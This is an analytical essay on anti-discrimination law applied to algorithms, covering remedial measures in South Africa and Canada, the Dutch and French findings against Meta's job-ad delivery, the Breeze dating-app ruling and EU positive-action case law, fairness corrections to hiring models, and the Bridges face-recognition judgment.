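Critics of these measures can appeal to the Constitution, which names non-racialism as a founding value. Judges who upheld the measures have made much of the critics' case themselves. The three who wrote separately in *Barnard* acknowledged that remedial measures often use the same racial categories as apartheid did, and described this as fighting fire with fire. Race has no bearing on ability. An employer who gives it too much weight encourages people to assume, usually wrongly, that a Black appointee got the job only because of race, so a rigid measure can demean the people it is meant to help. It can also distract from other disadvantages, such as being born poor. The critics can add that a growing share of applicants, Black and white, were born after 1994, and that sorting them by race continues a practice the Constitution was meant to end.

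Moseneke answered in *Van Heerden* that a non-racial society is the long-term goal, but that treating everyone identically before reaching it would leave existing inequality in place. Justice Sachs added that where the state imposed a disadvantage because of race, a remedy may take race into account. On the passage of time, Madlanga wrote in the insolvency case that twenty-four years is short in the life of a nation, and that white practitioners had more experience because the law had kept others out. None of them thought this reasoning justified every measure, and Sachs warned that a court must intervene if a measure flagrantly tramples on the interests of the advantaged group.

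This is a convincing case for redress, but a weaker one for classifying individuals by race. The pension rules in *Van Heerden* classified members by whether they belonged to the old fund, not by race, and Sachs thought that sorting the newcomers by race or party would have been "divisive and invidious". The police plan did classify people by race and sex, but Barnard ultimately did not challenge it, so the court did not have to defend it against the critics. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where a criterion closer to the disadvantage itself, such as missing out on the old pension, would serve the same purpose.

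### Canada's section 15(2)

Canada's test for protecting remedial programmes is easier to meet than South Africa's. In *Kapp* (2008), non-Aboriginal fishers challenged a federal programme that gave Aboriginal communities special rights to catch and sell fish. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the programme under section 15(2) of the Charter. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Supreme Court Approves Affirmative Action Program* (2008), a government has to show that a programme is meant to improve the situation of a disadvantaged group and that the group is identified by a protected ground. The programme's actual effect is not the main concern. Like Moseneke, the Canadian judges did not want to have to call a programme discriminatory before upholding it.

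Moreau (2018) objects that this shields programmes from review under section 15(1) if even one of their purposes is ameliorative. An alternative reading would treat that purpose as one factor weighing against a finding of discrimination. Watson Hamilton criticised *Kapp* for failing to accommodate claims by disadvantaged people whom a programme leaves out. South Africa's policy left out young Black insolvency practitioners in this way, and their exclusion was one reason the court struck down the whole policy. The Canadian court moved closer to this view in *Kanyinda*. By contrast, EU law treats positive action as a limited exception.

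### What a model would need to know

Suppose a South African employer uses a language model to shortlist applicants for a training scheme, and instructs it to favour people whom apartheid disadvantaged. To meet the first *Van Heerden* requirement, the model has to identify who belongs to the group. Mokgoro explained that belonging to a group that apartheid targeted is enough, so the model does not need each applicant's history. It can use the group that applicants declare, but if it infers the group from their names, the result depends heavily on how large the group is.

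Suppose the guess is right for 90 per cent of people in every group. If 700 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, the model favours 630 eligible people and 30 others, so 95 per cent of those it favours are eligible. If only 200 are eligible, it favours 180 of them and 80 others, and the share falls to 69 per cent, well below the figure Mokgoro found too low. In both cases, the model also leaves out a tenth of the eligible people solely because of their names.

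Meeting the second requirement takes evidence that the measure is likely to work. A single application can't provide that evidence, but the employer could run the model on last year's applicants, with and without the instruction, and count the people who gain a place. That would be better evidence than the Minister had for the insolvency roster. The trial would not show what would happen to those people afterwards, so the employer would also need to find out what happened to earlier trainees.

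The third requirement is the hardest for a model to assess from the applications it reads, because it depends on how much the unsuccessful applicants lose, what other openings they have and how long the measure will last. In *Van Heerden*, the people disadvantaged by the measure had a second pension, and the measure was limited to five years. Someone at the employer has to assess these factors and set an end date. Without an adopted plan, a model that favoured one group because of something it had learned in training would not be carrying out a measure "designed" to do anything, and the presumption of unfairness would apply.

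*Barnard* adds the requirement that the employer give the model current figures on how many people from each group hold posts at a given level, because a model that scores applications one at a time does not otherwise have them. A tester can then check whether the model treats the target as a quota by setting the figures so that one group is over-represented and submitting applications from that group with steadily stronger qualifications. If none succeeds, however strong, the target has become an absolute barrier, which Moseneke understood the Employment Equity Act to forbid.

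## Job adverts on Facebook: an advertising algorithm judged under indirect discrimination law

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears complaints under Dutch equality law, found that Facebook's advertising algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex in choosing which users saw job adverts. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and Global Witness, a British campaign group, had complained about Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's advertising in Europe. In opinion 2025-17, the Institute applied the kind of reasoning used in *Essop* and *D.H.* to a deployed machine-learning system.

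### How Facebook chooses an audience

An advertiser on Facebook first picks a target audience, such as adults in the Netherlands. Meta's delivery algorithm then decides which of those people actually see the advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that whenever a user could see an advert, Meta runs an auction among all the adverts aimed at that user. The adverts compete on their total value:

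total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf without telling them the amounts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the bid for a mechanic's job advert is 10 euros, Meta predicts that 1 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women would click, and the quality score is 0.02. The advert is worth 0.12 for a man and 0.07 for a woman. If the best competing advert is worth 0.10 in both cases, every man sees the job advert and no woman does, even though Meta predicts that women are half as likely as men to click. In practice, competing adverts vary in value, so the result would be less extreme, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest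 into a large difference in who sees the advert. Women who never see the advert can't click on it, so Meta collects little evidence that might correct its prediction.

### Global Witness's adverts

Global Witness first tested Facebook's advertising system in the UK in 2021, with adverts for genuine vacancies. It asked only for clicks and left the choice of audience to Facebook, according to *NGO submits complaints on allegedly discriminatory algorithms for job ads*, a summary by the law firm RPC. It later ran adverts in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India, South Africa and the UK. Global Witness reports in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that its only instruction about the audience for the Dutch and French adverts was to show them to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. The vacancies came from the job site Indeed, and the pictures and wording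 were gender-neutral, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in the interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, reported that across the six countries, men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for adverts for mechanic jobs, and women made up 78.6 per cent of the audience for adverts for preschool teaching jobs. Results in some individual countries were more lopsided.

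| Country and report | Job | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| France, 2023 | Psychologist | 88% women |
| France, 2023 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |

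The Dutch complaint used adverts for receptionist and mechanic jobs as its examples, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm. The receptionist advert's audience was mostly women, while the mechanic advert's was 96 per cent men. Either figure alone might only reflect who uses Facebook in the Netherlands, but together they rule out that explanation, because the same user base can't be both mostly women and mostly men.

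Running the adverts did not test whether men and women with the same interest in a job saw its advert equally often, so Meta could object that fewer women want to repair cars. But an auditor who compared only users with similar click histories would be controlling for the factor under challenge, which was the appeal tribunal's mistake in the prison chaplains' case. Differences in interest are relevant to justification, where Meta would have to prove them.

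### From presumption to finding

The Institute first had to decide whether equality law applied to Facebook, which was not the employer in any of these adverts. Prakken d'Oliveira report that the Institute treated offering job adverts on the platform as a service, and that Dutch law forbids service providers from discriminating on the basis of sex.

The neutral practice was the delivery algorithm, which optimises for clicks regardless of users' sex. The disadvantage was that women were less likely to learn about some jobs, and men about others. No individual had to prove that she had missed a particular vacancy. That would have been nearly impossible, because people don't know about adverts they haven't seen, whereas the claimants in *Essop* knew they had failed the exam. When a system withholds information, a complaint by an organisation that can test the system may be the only practical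 option.

The Institute accepted that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to Meta. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor said the company acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and gender. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the opinion's statement that Meta "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping via the algorithm". MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm can build a biased profile of users because it learns from what they click on.

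Meta publicly defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That restriction covers the advertiser's choice of audience, and Global Witness had not targeted either gender. The imbalance arose afterwards, when Meta's algorithm selected which users would see the adverts.

The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm specifically for stereotyping, investigate its extent, and take measures to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it did so. This goes further than Lady Hale's remark in *Essop* that a wise employer monitors its practices, because the Institute counted the failure to monitor against Meta. The Institute did not say how large an imbalance Meta could allow, or which measures would be enough.

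The complaint also alleged age discrimination, because some age groups had seen the adverts more than others, but the Institute found none. EU directives prohibit age discrimination at work but not in services generally, so the Institute's reasoning about services may not apply to every protected ground in other countries.

The Institute said that Meta had to revise the algorithm, but its opinions are not legally binding. According to experts cited by Dotto, a court would have to consider the findings if the dispute went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told her that the opinion could also lead the data protection regulator to impose fines or order changes to particular algorithms.

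### Was it really indirect?

Meta's admission about gender data raises the question from *CHEZ* of what the real reason for the treatment was. If the algorithm predicts that a user is less likely to click on an advert for a mechanic job because Facebook records her as a woman, and so doesn't show it to her, her sex is part of the reason she doesn't see it. That would point towards direct discrimination, for which Meta could not rely on the general defence of justification.

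The complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, which they could prove without access to Meta's system. They could see from the adverts who was shown each job, but not whether the gender entry in a user's profile, her past clicks or something else had produced the result. Meta could run a paired test, changing only the gender entry in a sample of profiles and recalculating the estimated action rates. If the rates changed, the case for direct discrimination would be strong. If they did not, interests and click history could still produce the same pattern, so deleting gender from the data would not necessarily answer the indirect claim.

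The French equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about the same system on 10 October 2025. Two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained together with Global Witness. The regulator found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination, in the translation quoted by HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The quoted words read like a definition of direct discrimination. Whether the discrimination is classed as direct or indirect makes no practical difference while Meta offers no successful justification, but it would if Meta went to court with a better one.

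The regulator recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to do so. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported on 4 November that Meta rejected the decision. A spokesperson said the company was "assessing our options". That deadline passed in about January 2026. When Bannor spoke to Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026, she called the Dutch opinion a precedent, but the interview included no mention of a court judgment since then or of any change to the delivery algorithm in response to either body.

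### Predicted interest as a justification

The Dutch and French findings do not completely bar companies from choosing an audience by predicting interest from past behaviour. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, Meta lost in the Netherlands because it failed to rebut the presumption and could not show that it monitored for stereotyping. Both bodies must have thought that Meta had not justified its practice, but a company that had measured the imbalance and tried to reduce it would have a stronger case.

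The algorithm would still have to pass the justification test in *CHEZ*. Showing people adverts they are likely to respond to is a legitimate aim, and predicting clicks serves it. Bannor objected that fitting a profile does not make someone suitable or qualified for the job. An employer needs good applicants, and a click is weak evidence that someone would be one. Meta could answer that it has no better evidence, since it doesn't learn who gets hired.

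Necessity would be harder to prove, because Meta had already built an alternative. In 2022 it settled a US Department of Justice case alleging that its delivery of housing adverts discriminated, and agreed to build a system that reduces such imbalances. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts in the United States. Under European law, Meta would have to explain why it could not do the same in the Netherlands. The harm to users would also count. Floriane Volt of Fondation des Femmes, in a statement quoted by HCAMag, said that the discrimination limits women's access to male-dominated sectors, which tend to pay better. Men who never see adverts for receptionist jobs also lose something, but on MacKinnon's view the two losses are not equivalent.

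### What outsiders could measure, and who had to act

Global Witness needed only a budget for adverts, not access to the model, its training data or Meta's staff. But it depended on Meta for the results. CNN reported that its figures on who saw each advert came from Facebook's Ad Manager, which advertisers use to run campaigns (Duffy and Dotto, 2023). The figures covered gender and age, and Bannor said her organisation suspected an effect of ethnic origin but could not see one in the results. A company could therefore make this kind of audit impossible by reporting less, so a rule that relies on outside testing should specify which breakdowns the operator has to publish.

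Official access can be of limited use. Under the American settlement, an outside reviewer receives figures for each housing advert every four months, recalculates the imbalance from them and compares the results with Meta's. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer runs no adverts of its own and has no privileged access to internal data, so it has limited means of checking the figures' accuracy. They recommend adding test adverts like those outside researchers already use.

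In the Dutch case, the duty to monitor fell on the company that operated the algorithm. This makes sense, because an employer who buys one advert cannot compare audiences across thousands of adverts or change how the auction works. The employer may still share responsibility. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, which describes an earlier experiment with job adverts on Facebook and Google, warns that advertisers who use such platforms could themselves be breaking the law.

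Meta built and ran the algorithm, so the Institute did not have to divide the duty between a developer and a deployer. If a recruitment agency used another company's language model to decide whom to tell about a vacancy, the agency would be providing the service, but perhaps only the developer could correct the model. The opinion suggests that the agency would have to monitor who hears about which jobs, but gives less guidance on what the agency could demand from the developer.

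### A numerical target

The American settlement supplies the threshold that the Dutch and French bodies did not set. For each advert, Meta compares two distributions. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advert views that Meta delivered over the previous thirty days to people within the advert's target audience. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular advert. The settlement calls the difference variance, and for sex the formula is

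variance = ½ × (|eligible ratio for men − delivery ratio for men| + |eligible ratio for women − delivery ratio for women|)

This is roughly the smallest share of views that would have to move from one group to the other for the two distributions to match. If men and women had equal eligible ratios in the Netherlands, the receptionist advert would have a variance of 47 per cent, the mechanic advert 46 and the chef advert 29. Under the American target for housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, variance by sex must be no more than 10 per cent in 91.7 per cent of adverts, and no more than 5 per cent in 84.5 per cent. The targets for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, are lower.

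So all three Dutch adverts would have been far over the limit. The limit's great advantage as an audit criterion is that two testers with the same data would get the same answer. But Imana and colleagues show that a platform could meet the target without giving anyone better access to housing or jobs.

- The formula counts views, not people. A platform could correct a shortage of women by showing the advert repeatedly to the same few women.
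- Every advert counts equally. Suppose 917 adverts have 1,000 views each and meet the 10 per cent limit, while 83 have a million views each and don't. The platform meets the target, although about 99 per cent of all views belong to adverts that fail.
- The platform can level down. If 6,500 men and 3,500 women see an advert and the eligible ratios are equal, the variance is 15 per cent. Cutting the men to 3,500 reduces it to zero without reaching one more woman, which on Fredman's view redresses nothing.

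The researchers also ran the same real adverts with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced variance, but the adverts reached fewer different people and cost more per person reached. Another method they tested, budget-splitting, reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost to advertisers. The higher cost and smaller reach therefore came from Meta's design, and a company could not easily use them to argue that no less discriminatory method was practical. A European audit criterion could borrow the formula, but it should count individuals, weight adverts by their audience, and require that correcting the imbalance does not reduce the number of people reached in the disadvantaged group.

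Meta's correction raises or lowers bids to bring a group's share of the views closer to its eligible ratio. The module that adjusts the bids does not receive each user's sex or race, but it uses measurements of how many men and women have seen the advert. A Dutch version would have to comply with EU law's limits on treating groups differently. The Institute had already considered those limits in 2023, when it told a dating app that it could correct its matching algorithm.

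## A dating app allowed to correct its matching: positive action in European law

On 6 September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the Dutch dating app Breeze that it was allowed, and even obliged, to stop its matching algorithm from disadvantaging people with dark skin or a non-Dutch background. Nobody had complained, but Breeze suspected the problem and asked the Institute whether correcting it would itself be discrimination. The ruling is advisory, like the later opinion on Meta.

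### How the app came to show some people less often

Breeze has no chat function. Two users who like each other's profiles go straight to arranging a date, and pay for it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that the app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so nobody can get round the algorithm by scrolling further.

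The algorithm estimated how likely two people were to match, using their profiles and the choices of earlier users, and favoured profiles with a high chance of a match. Breeze told the Institute that it did not know exactly how the algorithm made its estimates. In a survey, some users had said they saw too little ethnic diversity, and the company's own check suggested that the app showed dark-skinned users less often. Breeze explained that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity. Since most of its users were light-skinned, dark-skinned users had a lower chance of a match.

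Suppose a fifth of a dating app's users are dark-skinned and the rest are light-skinned. Everyone likes 30 per cent of the profiles from their own group and 20 per cent of those from the other group. If everyone sees every profile, 28 per cent of viewers like the average light-skinned user and 22 per cent like the average dark-skinned user. An algorithm that always picked the most popular profiles could turn this modest gap into the near-exclusion of dark-skinned users. Computer scientists call this popularity bias. New members are probably the most affected, because Breeze mostly shows them profiles that other users like in general, according to its explanation updated in November 2026.

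### The Institute's answer

The Institute accepted that users may have ethnic preferences when they choose a date. But Breeze sells a service, and if the service works worse for dark-skinned users, they have less access to it. The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no access to data on ethnicity or to users' photos. It found indirect discrimination, and since Breeze had offered no justification, the company had to remove the discriminatory effect. Doing so would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one, so it would not be preferential treatment.

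The Institute did regard a hiring programme at Eindhoven University of Technology as preferential treatment. In 2019 the university reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Institute rejected the programme at first, and approved it only after the university restricted it to disciplines where women held less than 35 per cent of posts.

The Breeze ruling rests on little evidence. The Institute accepted the company's assumptions without statistics, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm if it had tried. The finding on direct discrimination is also out of date, because Breeze now converts each profile's text and photos into a numerical representation, which the algorithm compares with others. A tester would have to check whether that representation captures skin colour.

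The Institute also left unclear how far the correction should go. In the example above, dark-skinned people are 20 per cent of users. If the app showed profiles in proportion to the likes they attract, dark-skinned users would get about 16 per cent of views. Suppose popularity bias has reduced this to 8 per cent. Raising it to 16 would stop Breeze from amplifying its users' preferences, which the Institute said Breeze may not do. Raising it to 20 would cancel the effect of the preferences themselves. The Institute said that showing dark-skinned users comparatively less often is discriminatory, which suggests 20, but it also accepted users' preferences, which suggests 16. Raising the share above 20 would look like a privilege for dark-skinned users.

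Equal exposure is also a poor target by itself. An app that showed every user only people of their own group would meet it, because each profile would get the same average number of views, but users who had asked for more diversity would see none.

### Kalanke, Marschall and Abrahamsson

If the Institute had classed the correction as positive action, Breeze would have faced much stricter rules. EU directives allow member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground, but do not oblige them to. South African and Canadian judges treated such measures as part of equality in *Van Heerden* and *Kapp*, whereas the CJEU has mostly treated them as an exception to it. The CJEU's main judgments on positive action concern women's employment.

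In *Kalanke* (1995), two candidates sought a post as section manager in Bremen's parks department. The management wanted to promote Eckhard Kalanke, but the staff committee objected, and the post went to Heike Glissmann (Brems, 1995, *Case Law*). The city's rule gave priority to an equally qualified woman wherever women were under-represented. The CJEU, then known as the European Court of Justice, held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" goes beyond promoting equal opportunities because it replaces equal opportunity with the result of equal representation.

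Two years later, in *Marschall*, the court upheld a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia. The rule also preferred equally qualified women, but it had what lawyers call a saving clause, which let reasons specific to an individual man tip the balance in his favour. The clause has meaning only if the employer assesses each candidate.

*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a chair in hydrospheric sciences at the University of Gothenburg. Times Higher Education's *Swedish job falls foul of EU rules* (2000) reported that Elisabet Fogelqvist got the post although the selectors had ranked Leif Anderson above her. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, Swedish law automatically gave preference to a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex, unless the difference in merit was so great that the appointment would breach a requirement of objectivity. The court rejected this rule.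 An employer may prefer a woman only if her qualifications are equal or nearly equal to the man's.

The court has been more lenient about measures taken before appointment. In *Badeck* (2000) it accepted minimum percentages of women based on their share of graduates in each discipline, though again without automatic preference.

### How a bonus of five points would fare

Suppose an employer uses a model that scores applicants out of 100. Women are under-represented in the job, so the employer adds five points to every woman's score.

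The bonus is automatic, which the court objected to in *Kalanke*. It moves every woman up before anyone has looked at her or the men she overtakes. The employer could ask a recruiter to review the results, but the recruiter would need the time, information and authority to reverse them.

Whether the bonus respects comparable qualifications depends on how precise the scores are. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) ask whether a woman with a score of 0.9 and a man with 0.92 are equally qualified. On the employer's scale these scores are 90 and 92, and the bonus puts her ahead. If the same person's score typically varies by three points from one set of interview questions to another, the difference between two people varies by about 4.2 points, and a two-point gap is little evidence that the man is better qualified. If scores vary by only 0.3 points, he is measurably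 better on whatever the model measures, and *Abrahamsson* becomes a serious obstacle to the bonus.

The same paper suggests a tie-break that might be lawful, which treats scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and prefers the under-represented group among those candidates. For a single post, this selects the same person as the five-point bonus, because under both rules the highest-scoring woman wins if she is within five points of the highest-scoring man. Any legal difference between the two therefore can't come from the arithmetic. The employer has to show that five points reflects real uncertainty about who is better, and that someone can still choose the other candidate.

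The bonus does worst on individual assessment because it takes no account of the men. A model whose only input is a standard form also cannot factor in circumstances the form doesn't cover. The employer would have to ask about those circumstances and have a person weigh the answers.

It is uncertain how these conditions would apply to Breeze, because the court developed them for job applications and "equally qualified" has little meaning in dating. But a fixed bonus for dark-skinned users would clearly be automatic.

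### When a correction is not positive action

Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections do not have to meet these conditions. Anyone who calls a correction positive action assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral, so that any departure from it favours someone. They identify three points at which this assumption can be false.

The data may be wrong because developers often cannot measure what they want to predict and use a substitute. If recruiters underrated women, their past decisions are a biased measure of women's ability, and a model trained on those decisions repeats the bias. The authors reason that if the recruiters discriminated, the model does too, and that removing the bias only stops the discrimination. Health systems in the United States used a model that predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their medical needs. Because hospitals and doctors had spent less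 on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

The model may also be less accurate for one group, perhaps because the training data includes fewer examples of that group. A developer can give those examples more weight in training, often without making the predictions worse for anyone else. But if a cancer is more common in women and the developer adds extra female patients to the training data, the data will overrepresent the cancer and the model may overestimate everybody's risk.

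Austria's employment service predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work, gave fewer resources to those with the best prospects and those with the worst, and called the system neutral. Sweden used similar predictions to give more help to people with the worst prospects. Even accurate predictions do not determine which policy to choose, so a service that switched from the Austrian policy to the Swedish one would not be departing from a neutral starting point.

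The argument is strongest for faulty data, since nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping an advantage that came from a measurement error. It is weaker where a gap reflects real inequality. If fewer women in an applicant pool have an engineering degree because of barriers they met at school, a model that reflects this gap is not mismeasuring anything. The authors accept that an employer that equalises selection rates anyway may be taking positive action, and that nobody can tell from the training data alone which kind of gap it contains. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Institute, describes the line between preferential treatment and preventing discrimination that stems from social inequality as a complicated normative question.

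Breeze falls close to that line. Its algorithm predicted whether users would like each other, and their likes accurately record that. Correcting for popularity bias fits the argument well because the app itself had added that disadvantage. Offsetting users' real preferences is harder to describe as fixing an error, and the Institute's ruling did not distinguish between the two.

### The case for requiring a legal basis

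The opposing view is that lowering a man's ranking because he is a man is direct discrimination, however good the company's reasons, and requires a specific exception. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, says of algorithms in general that a variable that explicitly refers to a protected group leads to direct discrimination unless a statutory exception applies. Legal scholars such as Philipp Hacker have likened the usual fairness metrics to quotas.

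Case law gives this view some support. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU held that insurers could not set premiums using sex as a substitute for factors such as life expectancy or driving behaviour. Weerts and colleagues themselves think that directly raising one group's scores would almost certainly breach equal treatment unless the characteristic causes the outcome being predicted.

The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, since both would reject a fixed bonus in most cases. They disagree mainly about corrections that use group membership to design or train a model but not to score people with it. Opponents go too far here if they treat any awareness of sex or race as suspect, because an employer can't discover indirect discrimination without comparing groups. But they are right to insist on a legal basis when a person's own group changes their result.

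Data protection law is a further obstacle because it prohibits companies, in principle, from processing data about ethnic origin. Breeze could ask users for explicit consent, but those who agreed might not be typical of the rest. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias under strict conditions, but its list of high-risk systems did not include dating apps when de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2025. In the talk *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, Crul (2024), one of the company's data analysts, described how Breeze tried to carry out an audit within these limits.

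Breeze could avoid both problems by correcting popularity bias without looking at ethnicity. One published method gives priority to users whose estimated chance of a match is low. Another makes every recommendation mutual, so an app that must show each active user ten profiles must also show that user to ten people. Both methods would help unpopular users of any ethnicity, so they give nobody a preference on a protected ground. But they would remove only the part of the disadvantage that popularity bias causes. Breeze has since chosen not to use the names and categories of the communities that users join, such as those for a particular nationality, because using them could introduce bias. It acknowledges that other data about shared communities can still reflect a user's own preferences.

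### Four corrections to one hiring model

Suppose a parcel company uses managers' past ratings of its staff to train a model that chooses team leaders. Women score five points lower than men on average. The company finds two causes. Managers had rated women lower than men whose teams performed equally well, and the model deducts points for career gaps, which turn out to be unrelated to performance.

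Adding five points to every woman's score would close the average gap, but it would use each applicant's sex to decide her result. A paired test would show this immediately. The bonus would also be inaccurate. A woman with no career gap, whose record the model had scored fairly, would get the same five points as a woman who had lost ten. A court would probably find direct discrimination, and an automatic bonus would not qualify as positive action.

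Removing career gaps from the model, like abolishing a height rule, changes the criterion for everyone, so men who took time out benefit too. This prevents indirect discrimination, and the company needs no special exception to do it. The effect may be small, though. Weerts warns that a learning algorithm can reproduce the same association through other features, and here it could infer the gaps from the dates of previous jobs. A company that kept deleting features, relevant or not, until men and women had equal scores would also be moving towards a hidden quota.

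Retraining on corrected labels deals with the managers' bias at its source. The company could replace their ratings with each team's record of deliveries and staff turnover, measured the same way for men and women. This is also prevention, since no group gets an advantage. If the average gap then falls from five points to two, the company can no longer blame the old ratings for the rest. It has to find out whether the new measure is flawed too, for example because women were given harder routes, or whether it can justify the difference.

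If the company has no better measure, it might keep the old ratings and raise women's before retraining, which is the disputed case. Weerts and colleagues would treat this as prevention if evidence supported the correction. A critic could answer that the model will learn to reward whatever women's records have in common, and so favour women indirectly. The size of the increase also matters. If comparable teams show that managers underrated women by four points, that evidence supports an increase of four points but not eight.

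| Correction | Does an applicant's own sex affect the score? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Add five points for every woman | Yes | Direct discrimination, unless it meets the conditions for positive action |
| Remove career gaps | No | Prevention of indirect discrimination |
| Retrain on team results | No | Prevention of discrimination |
| Retrain after raising women's old ratings | No, but the sex of past staff affects the training | Disputed; prevention if evidence supports the size of the increase |

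A developer who runs a standard debiasing program may not know which row applies. Such programs typically search for the most accurate model that keeps the gap between groups below a set limit, whatever caused the gap. Some reach the limit by making results worse for the better-off group. None of the 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used these methods, and several were reluctant to use them. Getting better labels takes more work. For example, a fraud office that has inspected only people it already suspected has to start inspecting some at random. Weerts found Dutch organisations doing this more often.

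## Police face recognition and prison risk scores: the duty to find out whether a tool is biased

South Wales Police scanned crowds with face recognition software for years without establishing whether it made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that this failure was unlawful in itself, although nobody had shown that the software was biased.

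Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that police cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, compares it with photographs on a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two images. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more of the people the police are looking for. In 2017 and 2018 the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

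### The public sector equality duty

Bridges relied on section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 and did not allege direct or indirect discrimination. Section 149 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Parliament passed the first version of this duty after an inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police.

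The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision but does not dictate the outcome. An authority must consider equality before it adopts a policy and for as long as the policy lasts, and it cannot delegate this task. If it lacks the information it needs, it must take reasonable steps to get it. It then decides for itself how much weight to give equality.

A lower court had found "an air of unreality" in Bridges's argument because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal held that this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such evidence. The duty also applies during trial deployments, when an authority most needs to learn what a system does.

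### What the force knew

South Wales Police assessed the software's effect on equality once, in April 2017, and saw no reason to investigate further. One of its constables, Dominic Edgell, later reviewed 290 alerts and reported no sign of bias.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Alerts for women were wrong more often than alerts for men, partly because many of them matched two women on the watchlist who had very generic features. About 98 per cent of both the correct and the false alerts concerned people Edgell classed as white north European.

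These percentages cannot show whether the software was biased, because Edgell counted only people who had set off an alert. Calculating each group's false alert rate also requires the number of people in that group who walked past. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white north European. If such people made up 1.5 per cent of the crowd, their false alert rate was roughly the same as everyone else's. If they made up 0.5 per cent, it was about three times as high, and if they made up 7 per cent, it was about a fifth as high.

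The force could not recover the missing number because it deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect privacy. The judges accepted this but held that the software still needed testing. The force could have tested it without keeping anyone's data, by asking volunteers of known sex and ethnic origin to walk past the cameras.

The force already knew that the software's accuracy varied between groups. Its procedures normally kept children off watchlists because the system was less accurate with "immature faces". They also capped false alerts at one in 1,000, but this was an average, so the rate could still differ widely between groups. If 2 per cent of a crowd had a false alert rate of 3 per cent and everyone else had a rate of 0.03 per cent, the system would stay under the cap even though the smaller group's rate was a hundred times the other's.

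### The manufacturer's secrecy and the human check

During the case, the force produced a statement from Paul Roberts, an employee of the software's supplier, who said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that nobody could rule out bias from that information. The court thought the supplier's secrecy might be understandable but held that it did not release the force from its own duty.

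Balanced training data does not guarantee equal error rates, and a tester can measure those rates without seeing the data. The training data therefore matters less than the judges and Jain suggest by concentrating on it, and a buyer needs permission to test the tool more than it needs the supplier's confidential information.

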